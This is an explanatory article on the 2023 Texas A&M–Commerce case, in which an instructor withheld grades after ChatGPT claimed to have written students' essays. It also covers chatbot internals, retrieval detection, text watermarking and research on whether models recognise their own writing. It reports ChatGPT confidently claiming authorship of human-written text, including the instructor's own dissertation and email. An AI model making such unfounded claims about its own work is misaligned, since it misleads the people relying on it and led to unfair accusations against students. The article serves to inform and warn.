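# Asking a chatbot whether it wrote a text, and whether language models recognise their own writing

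## The Texas A&M–Commerce case and the three questions it confused

Chatbots such as ChatGPT can write essays, letters and computer code that many readers cannot tell from a person's work. Someone who suspects that a text came from a chatbot may paste it into one and ask whether it wrote the text. The chatbot will usually answer, and its statement that it did or did not write the text is an authorship claim. How reliable these claims are depends on what information the chatbot has when it answers. Researchers have run controlled experiments to test how well language models recognise their own writing.

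People were acting on chatbots' claims about authorship before much of that research existed. In May 2023 an instructor at Texas A&M University–Commerce asked ChatGPT whether it had written his students' final assignments and withheld grades after it answered yes. (The Texas A&M University System (2024) has since renamed the university East Texas A&M University.) The case drew national attention in the United States, and it is useful to examine because the people involved were asking ChatGPT several different questions in nearly the same words.

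### What a chatbot is

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Its developers train it by having it predict what comes next in an enormous number of passages. The training procedure compares each prediction with the real continuation and slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions. A Washington Post report on the Texas case, reprinted in the Sun Journal, likened the result to an advanced version of auto-complete.

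The model works in tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word is often a single token, and a rarer one may take several. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software then picks one, usually by a random draw that favours the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A thousand-word essay takes more than a thousand steps. Because of the random draw, the same request can produce a different essay each time, which is part of why this kind of cheating is hard to prove. Unlike a plagiarised passage, a chatbot's essay usually matches no source that an instructor can look up, as Gecker (2023) pointed out in *College professors are in ‘full-on crisis mode’* for the Associated Press.

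A model's context is everything it can read when it answers. This includes the conversation so far, so an essay that a user pastes in becomes part of the context, and every token of the reply depends on it. A new conversation usually starts with little in the context beyond the user's first message.

A model trained only to predict text may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training text. Post-training is the further training that turns such a model into a chat assistant. Developers typically train it on sample conversations and on people's ratings of its replies, after which it tends to answer users' questions and write as "I". A chatbot is a post-trained model together with the software that passes messages to it and displays its replies. OpenAI launched the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, about six months before the Texas case began.

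### Jared Mumm's email

Jared Mumm taught in the university's department of agricultural sciences and natural resources. The students in his animal science course, most of them graduating seniors, had written three essays over the last months of the term. He emailed the class about their grades on Monday 15 May 2023 (the date in the AI Incident Database's *Jared Mumm* entry), just after the weekend's graduation ceremony.

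Mumm wrote that he had opened an account on "Chat GTP", meaning ChatGPT, and pasted in the students' responses, and that it "will tell me if the program generated the content". He had put everyone's last three assignments through "two separate times", and gave a 0 to students whose work came back both times as written by ChatGPT. Final grades were due at five that afternoon, and he would give everyone an "X", the university's mark for an incomplete. Anyone unhappy with the result could complete a new assignment. Some of the later confusion came from mixing up the two marks. The trade publication Inside Higher Ed explained that the X was for the whole class and the 0 was for those Mumm judged guilty.

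Mumm's worry was common among teachers that spring. In the online grading portal he told one student, "I have to gauge what you are learning not a computer." He checked every paper twice, which helps against occasional random errors. If a chatbot wrongly answered yes to a human-written essay one time in ten, at random, it would do so twice in a row about one time in a hundred. But if it answered yes to human-written essays nine times in ten, it would do so twice in a row about 81 times in a hundred, and the second check would catch very little. Mumm could not know which case applied, because he had not tried ChatGPT on anything whose author he already knew.

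According to NBC News' *College instructor put on blast for accusing students of using ChatGPT* (2023), he reported that ChatGPT had claimed to have written every final assignment. This was a reason to doubt the test. Every student may have cheated on every paper, but a test that gives everybody the same result would explain the finding at least as well.

The same day, a Reddit user called DearKick, who was engaged to one of the students, posted a screenshot of the email to r/ChatGPT, a forum that then had 1.6 million members. DearKick wrote in the title that the professor "fails entire class of seniors blocking them from graduating", and added that the student had never heard of ChatGPT before the accusation. Rolling Stone reported the story the next day, and other outlets followed. The university confirmed to NBC News that Mumm had sent the email.

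### ChatGPT's answers about Mumm's own writing

Reddit users then ran the check that Mumm had skipped. One of them, Delicious_Village112, pasted in an excerpt from Mumm's doctoral dissertation and asked whether ChatGPT or another AI had written it. TweakTown's *Professor fails his entire class after ChatGPT told him they all cheated* quoted the reply, which began with "Yes" and stated that the passage "could indeed have been generated by a language model like ChatGPT", given the right prompt, and had several characteristics "consistent with AI-generated content". Other users pasted in Mumm's email to the class. The reply began "Yes, I wrote the content you've shared", then added that ChatGPT would have no record if someone had used it to help draft an email.

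The dissertation was a good control, meaning a case where the tester already knows the correct answer and can see whether the method finds it. Mumm submitted *Production and welfare of sows and pigs in lactation* to Kansas State University in 2021, and ChatGPT did not exist until late 2022, so the right answer to "did you write this?" was no. With a student's essay, only the student knew the answer, and Mumm could not tell whether a yes from ChatGPT was right. The excerpt was also similar to the essays he had been testing, since it was formal prose about livestock and the students had been writing about agricultural science.

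The email makes a weaker control. Mumm wrote it after ChatGPT came out, with an account already open, so nobody else can strictly rule out that he had help. (TweakTown thought it safe to assume that he had none, given his evident opinion of ChatGPT, and that seems right.)

The dissertation test also has limits. The parts of the email that news outlets quoted do not include the question Mumm typed, so the Reddit user may have worded it differently, and a small change of wording could change the answer. Read strictly, the reply was not false, because a language model *could* have produced a passage like that one. But the same is true of almost any competent academic prose, and a busy instructor who sees "Yes" at the start of the reply may not notice that the rest of the sentence is only about what is possible.

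Other people got similar results with their own writing. A writer for Forbes gave ChatGPT sentences he had written himself, and it claimed to have written them, according to NBC 5's *TAMU-Commerce Instructor Accuses Class of Using ChatGPT on Final Assignments*. Several commenters in the Reddit thread reported the same thing, and the radio station KPEL repeated their view that ChatGPT would almost always answer yes. The evidence doesn't support "almost always", because people are much more likely to post surprising screenshots on Reddit than dull ones. The examples show that ChatGPT in May 2023 would readily claim text that people had written, but not how often it did so.

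Plagiarism Today's *Professor Falsely Accuses Students of ChatGPT Plagiarism* pointed out that Mumm would probably have discovered the problem quickly if he had tested ChatGPT on writing he knew to be human and writing he knew to be AI-generated. He would have needed the human writing to measure how often ChatGPT wrongly says yes, and the AI writing to check whether it says yes when it should. If it says yes to both, a yes about a particular essay tells the tester nothing.

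### What happened to the students

The first reports overstated the outcome. The technology site Futurism wrote that Mumm had flunked the entire class. Business Insider's *A Texas professor failed more than half of his class* reported that the university was withholding diplomas as a result, and The Independent's *Texas professor misuses ChatGPT and fails most of class for AI plagiarism* gave a similar account. Texas A&M University-Commerce then confirmed in a statement that nobody had failed the class and that it had barred nobody from graduating because of the issue. Some students had received a temporary grade of X to give them and Mumm time to determine whether they had used AI in their assignments "and, if so, at what level".

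These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A student could get a zero on an assignment without failing the course, and the X kept the course grade open. The status of the diplomas is less clear. After a meeting with Mumm and several administrators, DearKick posted an update, reproduced by KPEL, saying that a little over half of the class had their diplomas on hold while the university investigated each student. The administrators reasoned that they were not stopping anyone from graduating, because a hold is not a denial. Michael Johnson, a university spokesman, told The Washington Post that several students had chosen to write the new assignment, due that Friday, and that their diplomas would stay on hold until they finished it. So the university's statement was accurate, but some people who had already walked across the stage did not have a diploma, in part because of ChatGPT's answers.

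A record of the writing process cleared the first student. One senior told the Post that she had written her essays in Google Docs, which stores timestamps, and had brought this evidence to a meeting with Mumm. DearKick's update described one student whom the timestamps had cleared and to whom Mumm had apologised. DearKick had earlier complained that Mumm ignored emails from three students offering the same kind of proof. Timestamps can mislead, since a student could retype a chatbot's essay by hand. Still, a document that grew and changed over several sittings is evidence of how the essay was written, which ChatGPT's answers were not.

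Mumm had some grounds for suspicion. According to DearKick, administrators told the meeting that at least two students had admitted using ChatGPT during the semester. The university's own statement mentioned only one. Kotaku's *Entire class of college students almost failed over false AI accusations* (2023) reported that this student had not used it for the final assignment, and NBC 5 noted that the university did not say whether it had confirmed AI use in anyone's final work. DearKick observed that the admissions made things harder for the students who had done nothing wrong. If ChatGPT says it wrote every paper, its answers cannot distinguish the students who used it from the rest of the class. The university learned about those one or two students only because they came forward.

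Mumm at first resisted the students' protests, then reversed his position and apologised, according to *ChatGPT episode at A&M-Commerce receives national attention on social media* (2023), a report by the local public radio station KETR that again relied on DearKick's account. Gecker reported in August 2023 that most of the class had been cleared, but she gave no numbers and did not say what happened to the others. The university announced that it was developing policies on AI in coursework and working to adopt AI detection tools.

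### Three questions about where a text came from

Mumm wanted to know if "the program generated the content". That phrase can mean at least three things, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

*Did this chatbot, in some conversation, produce this text?* This question is about an event, in which someone typed a request and the chatbot replied with these words. The evidence for it would be a record, such as the student's chat history or any logs the company keeps. A record can also be evidence that the student wrote the text, as the Google Docs timestamps were. Style is poor evidence, because a text can look exactly like ChatGPT's work without ChatGPT having produced it. Mumm asked ChatGPT this question from an account he had just opened for the purpose. Any student who used ChatGPT would have done so from a different account, and ChatGPT could not consult other people's conversations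 when it answered him.

*Did a copy of the same model produce it?* A company runs many copies of one model at the same time, all with identical weights, and each copy has access only to the context of its own conversation. Unlike the previous question, this one is like asking which make of typewriter produced a letter, rather than which individual machine. The text itself can be evidence here, because a model may have habits of wording that run through everything it writes and that people and other models do not share. Someone with access to the model could also compute the probability it assigns to each token of the text, though a high probability would not prove much alone, since plenty of human writing is predictable too. Researchers use the term self-recognition for a model's ability to tell text generated by its own weights from text by people or other models, and they can measure it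 by showing the model texts whose origin they know.

Anyone asking this needs to name the model, not just the chatbot. In May 2023 ChatGPT offered both GPT-3.5 and the newer GPT-4. Ian Linkletter, a librarian at the British Columbia Institute of Technology, told The Washington Post that the detector from the plagiarism-detection company Turnitin could flag writing by GPT-3.5 but not by GPT-4. If the two models were different enough for a detector to catch one and miss the other, it would be unwise to assume that either could recognise the other's essays.

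*Did any AI produce it?* This is AI-text detection, and it is the closest of the three questions to what the university was trying to establish. Detection relies on features that AI-written texts share and human-written texts lack. A detection method should be judged by its results on texts of known origin, especially its false-positive rate, the share of human-written texts that it wrongly labels as AI-written. In 2023 those results were often poor. Stephanie Laggini Fiore, an associate vice provost at Temple University, was part of a team that tested Turnitin's detector that summer, and she described it to Gecker as "incredibly inaccurate". It did best at confirming human work and worst on texts that mixed human and AI writing. Mixed texts are awkward for all three questions because each is phrased as if a text had a single author, so it was sensible of the university to add "at what level".

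The questions are nested. If this chatbot wrote the essay, then some copy of its model did, and if a copy of that model wrote it, then an AI did. But an AI could have written the essay without this chatbot or its model having done so. If a student had got all three essays from a rival company's chatbot, a ChatGPT that could perfectly recognise its own model's writing would have correctly denied writing them, and under Mumm's rule the student would have received full credit for three machine-written essays. A perfect AI-text detector would have caught this student, but it could not have shown whether ChatGPT wrote the essays. Neither method would have caught a student whose roommate wrote the essay.

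The replies that the Reddit users collected also mix up these questions. Asked about Mumm's email, ChatGPT said "Yes" and claimed to have written it, which is a statement about an event, but then mentioned that it would have no record of that event. Asked about his dissertation, it again began with "Yes" but then answered a question not on the list, whether a language model could write such a passage. A rule that counted yeses would have treated both replies as confirming that ChatGPT wrote the text.

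## What a chatbot can consult when it is asked

ChatGPT answered Mumm's question the way it writes a recipe or a poem, by producing one token after another. We can look for what its "Yes" could have been based on by following a pasted essay through the program and checking where information about the essay's origin might come in.

### From the pasted essay to "Yes"

The chatbot's software first splits the essay and the question into tokens, roughly 1,300 for every thousand words of English. It puts them into the context after any standing instructions from the company, then adds a marker to show that the chatbot's reply comes next. The model then computes a probability for every token that could open the reply. For example, it might give "Yes" a probability of 0.7, "No" 0.2, and other openings such as "It" and "Based" a total of 0.1. The software picks a token at random according to these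 probabilities, so about seven replies in ten would begin with "Yes".

The model then computes the next token with "Yes" or "No" already in place. In the text it learned from, people who begin with "Yes" usually go on to say why, so a reply that begins with "Yes" tends to continue with reasons for yes, like the "characteristics" that ChatGPT mentioned in its reply about Mumm's dissertation. If the draw had come out as "No", the reply would probably have continued with reasons for no. Many newer chatbots write out reasoning before they reply, which can change the odds of each answer, sometimes for the better. But the reasoning comes from the same model and adds no new facts about where the essay came from.

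If Mumm asked the same question about the same essay in a new conversation, the second answer was another random sample with the same probabilities as the first. If he asked again in the same conversation, the first answer was in the context and would have made the second more likely to match it.

None of these steps looks up what ChatGPT has written for other people. The calculation has two inputs, the context and the weights, and the weights stay the same while people use the model. An essay that ChatGPT writes for a student becomes part of that conversation's context, but the model that answers the instructor a week later has the same weights it would have had if the student had never used it. A company may later train a new model on some of its users' conversations, but training makes small adjustments to the weights over an enormous number of passages and does not produce a list of who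 asked for what.

### The conversation, memory, style and tools

A chatbot sometimes has evidence of whether it wrote a text. The simplest case is when the text comes from the current conversation. If a user asks for an essay and later pastes it back into the same chat, the context contains the essay twice, and the software has marked the first copy as the chatbot's own. The model can match the two copies and answer "yes" based on that record, which covers only that conversation. Separately, researchers have looked for internal signals that a model might carry about words it has just produced.

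*Memory* extends the record to the user's other conversations. ChatGPT and several rival chatbots offer a feature that saves notes about a user, or searches the user's earlier chats, and adds what it finds to the context before the model answers. This too can help establish whether the chatbot produced the text, as long as it did so in a conversation on the same account. The record would be patchy, because an essay from March may survive only as a note that the user studies animal science. It might even have misled Mumm, because on a second pass a memory feature could have found the essay in his earlier chats, where he had pasted it himself.

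A model's weights hold *knowledge of style*. The model has learned which phrasings are common in which kinds of text, and this may let it judge whether a passage resembles its own writing or AI writing in general. That could help it answer whether a copy of the same model, or any AI, wrote the text, but not whether a particular conversation took place. How well models use this knowledge has to be tested experimentally.

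*Tools* are other programs that the chatbot's software lets the model call. The results go back into the context. OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?*, a help page updated in late October 2026, lists web search, a code interpreter and a "deep research" mode, and states that search is on by default. With search, a chatbot might find Mumm's dissertation under his name and dated 2021, which would be an excellent reason to answer no. A student's homework is rarely on the web, so a search would usually find nothing, which would not be evidence either way. A tool that searched the company's logs could show whether the chatbot had produced the text, and a watermark detector could show whether one of the company's models probably wrote some of it. An AI-text detector would check whether any AI did.

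### What OpenAI has told teachers

OpenAI has warned teachers against asking ChatGPT about authorship since at least September 2023, less than four months after Mumm's email. Business Today (2023) reported then that OpenAI's list of answers for educators said ChatGPT has no "knowledge" of what content could be AI-generated. The current version, *How can educators respond to students presenting AI-generated content as their own?*, was updated in late August 2026. It still says of ChatGPT's replies to "did you write this [essay]?": "These responses are random and have no basis in fact." OpenAI's *Can I ask ChatGPT if it wrote something?* had the same sentence in June 2026 and added that ChatGPT has no knowledge of "what it generated".

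OpenAI was more careful on the October 2026 page, where it wrote that ChatGPT "can't reliably determine whether text was AI-generated or whether it wrote the text", and that its answers "are not reliable evidence of authorship".

The newer wording is better. "Random" is right in that the software draws each token by chance, but it suggests a coin toss, and Mumm reported that ChatGPT had claimed to have written every final assignment. With a fair coin, the chance of getting a yes for each of just twenty papers is about one in a million. A teacher who expects random answers may take a run of consistent ones as a sign that the method works, but an answer can depend heavily on the text and the wording of the question and still be worthless as evidence. "No basis in fact" is also too strong for a chat in which ChatGPT did write the text a few messages earlier. Either version would still have been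 enough to stop Mumm.

OpenAI tells teachers who want evidence that some have found it useful to have students share their ChatGPT conversations. A shared conversation is a direct record of what ChatGPT wrote, but the student decides which conversations to share.

### Searching the company's records

Unlike its model, the company can keep a copy of every reply, because its servers produce them all. It could in principle search those copies for a student's essay, but a student could easily defeat a search for identical wording by changing some of the words.

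Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, proposed searching by meaning instead. The company that runs the model stores every output in a database. When someone submits a text, software computes a numerical summary of its meaning and compares it with those of the stored outputs. It reports a match if the closest one is similar enough. The team set the similarity threshold so that 1% of human-written texts would wrongly count as matches.

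They designed the method to withstand paraphrase, which defeated the other detectors they tried. They trained a model called DIPPER to reword whole paragraphs and reorder their content while keeping the meaning. With false positives again at 1%, a detector called DetectGPT caught 70.3% of texts from GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, before DIPPER reworded them and 4.6% afterwards. Retrieval did far better. In a search of 15 million stored outputs, it found 97.3% of the paraphrased passages that continued text from books and 80.4% of those that continued text from Wikipedia. Detectors that rely on style may get worse as AI writing comes to resemble human writing, but a search of stored outputs works equally well however human the outputs sound.

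Krishna and colleagues thought that even a 1% false positive rate was probably too high in practice. At that rate, an instructor who checked a hundred honest essays would expect one false match. A class that answers a single set question is also a hard case, because the essays will resemble each other in meaning, as well as whatever the chatbot wrote for anyone else who typed in that question. The similarity measure does seem able to distinguish a shared topic from shared content, since it gave an average of 0.09 to random pairs of paragraphs from the same book and 0.76 to human paraphrases. Two answers to one exam question would presumably score somewhere in between.

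Retrieval can still fail when a text has been paraphrased repeatedly. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) reports an experiment in which rewriting texts five times in succession reduced retrieval accuracy by 75%. The survey notes that it is unclear whether the search missed texts that still meant the same thing or whether the rewriting had changed their meaning.

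Retrieval comes closest to answering Mumm's question of whether ChatGPT had produced these essays in some conversation. If OpenAI found a match, it would still have to check what the student had typed in. When a student writes an essay and asks ChatGPT to correct the commas, ChatGPT returns the whole essay, and the database stores it as ChatGPT's output. Since only the owner of a model has its outputs, an instructor would also need to ask every AI company separately.

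The larger obstacle is privacy, which the survey also raises. The company would have to keep everything its model writes, including replies about users' health, marriages and legal troubles, and probably replies that users thought they had deleted. If outsiders could search the database, anyone who submitted a text and got a match would learn something about a stranger's conversation. Regulators have considered the idea anyway. The second draft of the European Union's code of practice on marking AI content called for "centralized logging or fingerprinting" alongside other methods, according to the newsletter writer mvidmar. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, have both introduced watermarks for text.

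### How a text watermark works

A watermark leaves a pattern in a text that people are very unlikely to produce by accident, so a company can test for it without keeping any record of the text. Checking instead whether a model would have chosen the same words would flag too much human prose, as the software blogger Sean Goedecke pointed out, and running all of a company's models on every submitted text would cost too much.

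Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". Either "overcast" or "grey" could come next, and normally a random number determines which one Claude writes. With a watermark, software computes that number from a secret key and the few preceding words. The choice still looks random to a reader, but anyone who has the key can recompute the number and check whether the text matches it.

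Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2024. SynthID-Text chooses each word through a tournament among candidates. In a simplified version with one round, the key and the preceding words give every word in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1, as if by coin toss. The software draws two candidates using the model's ordinary probabilities and keeps the one with the higher score, or picks at random if they tie. The preceding words change at each position, so every word is scored again. "Overcast" scores higher than "grey" in some places and lower in others, and over many texts neither becomes more common than it would otherwise be.

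The detector computes the scores again and takes their average. A person who writes without the key pays no attention to the scores, so human text averages about 0.5. For watermarked text the expected average is

1/2 + (1 − C)/4,

where C is the probability that the two draws give the same word. If "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely and nothing else is possible, C is 1/2 and the average is 0.625. Over 100 choices of that kind, watermarked text would collect 62 or 63 ones, and human text would reach 63 by luck less than one time in a hundred. Over 400 such choices the expected number is 250, which human text would reach less than one time in a million. This is why detection improves with length.

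The formula also shows that a watermark cannot work where the next word is almost certain. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", another of Anthropic's examples, the only right word is "Mathematica". C is then close to 1, the average falls back to 0.5, and the word carries no trace of the key. The strength of a watermark therefore depends on entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next piece of text. Factual passages and computer code have little entropy, so their watermark is weaker than a personal essay's.

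OpenAI's watermark, textGrain, lets developers decide how much of this entropy to use for the signal. Anna Desmarais reported the company's results from tests on psychology questions in *AI Text Watermarking May Not Be Able to Meet the E.U.'s New Rules*. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of passages of 200 tokens (some 150 words) and in about 95% of passages twice as long. In another test with 400-token passages, detection fell from 92% to 66% when the testers replaced a tenth of the words with synonyms, and to 17% when they replaced up to a quarter. A student with a thesaurus could make such changes in a few minutes. Each changed word weakens the signal at several positions, because the detector also needs the original word to score the words that follow.

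### Who can run a check, and on what

As of early December 2026, members of the public can check images far more easily than text. Google's *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* tells users to upload a picture to Gemini, Google's chatbot, and ask about it. Google later extended the feature to video. Gemini scans the file for a SynthID watermark and then uses "its own reasoning" to write the reply, so in this case the chatbot does consult something relevant when asked where a file came from. The reply is still text from a model, and Engadget's *How to use Google's SynthID AI detection website* says that people who distrust generative AI will find it hard to trust Gemini's answer. Google's separate SynthID Detector site, open to everyone since October 2026, gives the scan result directly. It recognises images, video and audio from Google and from partners including OpenAI.

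The public checkers from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic do not test pasted text for a watermark. Google added its text watermark to Gemini in 2024, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind open-sources AI text watermarking for Gemini*. However, its public detector does not accept text, according to Mynavi News' *AI生成コンテンツの"透かし"をWebで確認 Google「SynthID Detector」一般公開* (2026). Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* lists images, video and audio as uploads that Gemini itself can check, but not text. OpenAI has a public site that checks images and audio. For text detection, it accepts applications only from researchers and expert organisations, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI is adding watermarks to ChatGPT text in the EU*. Anthropic's public checker reads the signed labels that Claude attaches to files. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* also describes a text detector in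 private preview, which educational organisations, among others, can apply to use. A university might therefore get access, but an instructor cannot paste an essay into Claude and have it run the test.

The companies have made this progress largely because of the EU's AI Act, which has required providers to mark AI-generated content since August 2026 and gave services already on the market until 2 December to comply. On the day that deadline passed, Byrne's *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise their own creations* (2026) quoted Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist formerly at OpenAI who proposed an early text watermark. He was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public still had no effective detection tools.

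A negative result from any of these detectors does not show that a person wrote the text. Another company's model may have written it, with a different key or no watermark. The passage may be too short, or someone may have edited it. It may also come from a time or place without watermarks. Clubic's *L'UE impose un marquage pour les contenus générés par IA*, citing Le Monde, reported that OpenAI switched on ChatGPT's text watermark in November 2026, only for users in the EU. An essay that ChatGPT writes for a student in Texas today would therefore normally have no watermark.

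A positive result is more informative, but it identifies only the company's model, not the user or the conversation. Anthropic also warns that the test cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. Translation is the most awkward case for a teacher. If a student writes an essay in Spanish and has Claude translate it into English, the whole essay carries the watermark because Claude chose every English word, even though the argument is the student's own.

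## The yes-or-no question about a single text

Mumm gave ChatGPT one essay at a time and asked whether it had written the essay. Researchers use the same procedure in the single-text test. They show a model one text in a new conversation, ask whether the model wrote it, and repeat this with hundreds of texts whose authors they know.

The answers depend on the model's *sensitivity*, which is how well it can tell its own texts from everyone else's, and its *response policy*, which is how readily it says yes, whatever the text. A yes alone doesn't reveal which of the two produced it. ChatGPT reportedly claimed to have written all of the class's final assignments, as would a model with no sensitivity and a strong tendency to say yes.

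### Yes-rates and balanced accuracy

A model's yes-rate is the share of texts it claims as its own. The tester works it out separately for the model's own texts and for texts by others. If the two rates are equal, the answers contain no information about authorship, and this holds whether both are 2% or both are 98%. Balanced accuracy combines the two rates into one score:

BA = ½[P(yes | own) + P(no | other)]

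P(yes | own) is the share of its own texts that the model says it wrote, and P(no | other) is the share of others' texts that it says it didn't write. A model scores 50% if it guesses, always says yes, or always says no. To score higher, it has to say yes more often to its own texts than to others'.

Raw accuracy, the share of correct answers, can be misleading. Suppose a tester shows a model 300 texts, of which 100 are its own. A model that always answers no is right about the other 200, so its raw accuracy is 66.7%, but its balanced accuracy is ½(0 + 1), or 50%. A second model answers yes to 89 of its own 100 texts (89%) and 144 of the other 200 (72%). It is right 145 times out of 300, a raw accuracy of only 48%, but its balanced accuracy is ½(0.89 + 0.28), or about 58%. The first model has a much higher raw accuracy even though only the second shows any ability to tell its own texts from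 the others.

The second model's yes-rates are real. Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) measured them for xAI's Grok 4 Fast in *Style, Not Self*.

### How readily models claim a text

Barkhordar and Thapa had five models solve short Python programming problems from three standard collections totalling 571 problems. They then showed each model all of its own solutions and all those of two other models, one solution at a time, so a third were its own. The prompt included the problem, an instruction to the model to consider its coding style and naming conventions, and the question "did you generate this code?" The model could reply only "yes" or "no".

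The ranges below cover the three collections.

| Model | Yes to own code | Yes to others' code | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0–5% | 2–6% | 49–51% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 31–39% | 24–35% | 52–54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59–88% | 58–87% | 51–54% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 76–97% | 72–89% | 52–58% |

The models differed greatly in how often they said yes, but hardly at all in how well they could tell their own texts from others. GPT-5 never said yes in 1,668 items, while Grok claimed nearly every text in one of the collections. Yet balanced accuracy stayed between 49% and 58% in all 15 combinations of model and collection, and only two of the 15 scores, both Grok's, were still statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. Ranking the models by raw accuracy, which ran from 38% to 67%, would mostly rank them by how often they said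 no. Claude Haiku's raw accuracy on one collection was 65.7%, slightly lower than that of a program that always prints "no".

Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, tested models on prose, which is closer than code to the essays Mumm's students wrote. They also asked a plainer question: "Did you generate this text?" The ten models were GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4, and four models from Chinese companies (DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5). Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and another 100 of about 500 words, on topics such as remote work and biodiversity. Each then judged all 1,000 texts of each length. A tenth of these were its own, so a model that always answered no would have been right 90% of the time.

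No model beat that. Average accuracy was 82.1% on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones. DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 almost never answered yes, so they missed nearly all of their own texts. GLM-4.5 answered yes for nearly half of the texts.

Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly said no to the short texts and yes to the long ones. The lowest score on the long texts was 11.4%, and it was almost certainly Gemini's, because a model can score that low only by claiming at least 87% of the texts that other models wrote. Bai and colleagues had expected longer texts to help, since they contain more clues to style. They found that Gemini's reasoning before answering went into much more detail about vocabulary, structure and tone when the text was long. A model that lists more features may find more that seem to fit its own style, but the study does not establish this.

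### How much recognition is left

Bai and colleagues concluded that the models consistently fail at self-recognition, which is a little stronger than their results support. They compared accuracy with the 90% that a model would get by always answering "no", but a model can have a real ability to recognise its own texts and still score below that. They also reported F1, which is high only if a model claims most of its own texts and most of its claims are right, and every model scored below 30%. On their test, a model that claimed 60% of its own texts and 30% of everyone else's would get an accuracy of 69% and an F1 of about 28%. Both scores look like failure, but its balanced accuracy would be 65%.

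If a model nearly always says no, its answers can hide any ability it has to tell its own texts from others'. Suppose it gives "yes" a probability of 4% for its own texts and 1% for others'. It will say no to almost everything, and a tester who records only the answers would need many texts to notice the difference. Barkhordar and Thapa acknowledge this problem with GPT-5 and suggest that the probabilities would be a better measure.

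St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, partly got around the problem by telling each model that half of the texts were its own, which gave it less reason to give the same answer every time. They used 250 requests, including summaries, ordinary chatbot conversations and code, and scored the answers by balanced accuracy. Models tend to claim good writing as their own, so the team also estimated how each would do against a rival whose answers people rate equally highly. These estimates averaged 54% across 23 model configurations, and 19 were reliably above 50%. Claude Opus 4.1 did best at about 61%, followed by GPT-4.1 at 60%. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite was reliably below 50%.

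Models recognise their own writing only weakly, and letting them reason first does not reliably improve this. With reasoning switched on, Claude Opus 4.1 fell to about 58%, while Kimi K2 rose from 50% to 55%.

In another version of the test, St. Amand and colleagues placed the text in the conversation as though it were the model's own earlier reply, which a developer can do through a model's programming interface. They asked the model whether the text was its original output. All twelve models in this analysis scored within five points of 50%. A chatbot can use the conversation as a record of what it wrote, but it will probably not notice if somebody has tampered with that record.

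Results for smaller and older open models are mixed. In *Cognitive Surgery*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that three models with about eight billion weights each averaged between 39% and 49%, although their internal states differed depending on who had written the text. One of the three, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 49% there but about 55% in St. Amand and colleagues' analysis. None of these experiments included the strongest models of late 2026, and St. Amand and colleagues found that models people rate more highly tend to do better.

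The models score low on code even though it contains clues to which model wrote it, and their yes-or-no answers make very little use of those clues. Barkhordar and Thapa trained a simple classifier to identify which of their five models had written a given solution, using only short sequences of characters. It was right 73% of the time on one of the collections, where guessing would score 20%.

### Naming one model out of ten

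A teacher who gets a no might next ask which AI wrote the essay. Bai and colleagues also tested this by showing each model the same texts with a list of the ten candidates and asking which had most likely written each one. The models were right between 10% and 11% of the time at both lengths, compared with 10% for guessing.

The wrong answers favoured OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which had written 40% of the texts but received 94% of the attributions for short texts and 97.7% for long ones. Only five of the ten models ever named themselves on the short texts, and only four on the long ones. GPT-4.1 always named itself, but other models also named it far too often, whoever the author was.

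Bai and colleagues asked each model "Who are you?" ten times. Nine models always named the right model family, so an inability to identify themselves can't be the main explanation for their results. GLM-4.5 was right half the time and otherwise identified itself as Claude, which may be part of why it claimed so many texts.

The written reasoning of four of the models suggests another explanation. They often described GPT, Claude and sometimes Gemini as top-tier and attributed good writing to them. At one point GPT-5 said that "gpt-5" could not be a real name because OpenAI had not released it yet. It also attributed a text to Claude because Claude often uses phrases like "not merely X but Y". Gemini had written that text, and the team's count showed that Gemini used "not merely" more than any other model and much more than Claude. Written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what determines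 a model's answer, but here it agrees with the models' attributions.

Anyone investigating a student is most likely to suspect ChatGPT already. If a chatbot then names a GPT model as the author, the answer will seem to confirm the suspicion, even though the chatbot would probably have named GPT or Claude for almost any text.

### The high scores of 2023

*AI Content Self-Detection for Transformer-based Large Language Models* (Caiado and Hahsler, 2023), an early study of chatbots, found much better results. Caiado and Hahsler tested the September 2023 versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard (later Gemini). Each chatbot wrote a short essay on each of 50 topics. For comparison, Caiado and Hahsler collected 50 passages on the same topics from the BBC's website. They then asked each chatbot, in a new session, to check whether a text matched its own "text patterns and choice of words".

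Bard was right 94% of the time, ChatGPT 83% and Claude 45%. These are also balanced accuracies, because half of the texts were the chatbot's own. The published figures imply that Bard answered yes for 48 of its own essays and 4 BBC passages, ChatGPT for 45 and 12, and Claude for 2 and 7.

ChatGPT wrongly identified about a quarter of the human-written passages as its own, so Mumm could not have safely relied on even this apparently good result. In a class of honest students, about one essay in four would have led to a false accusation.

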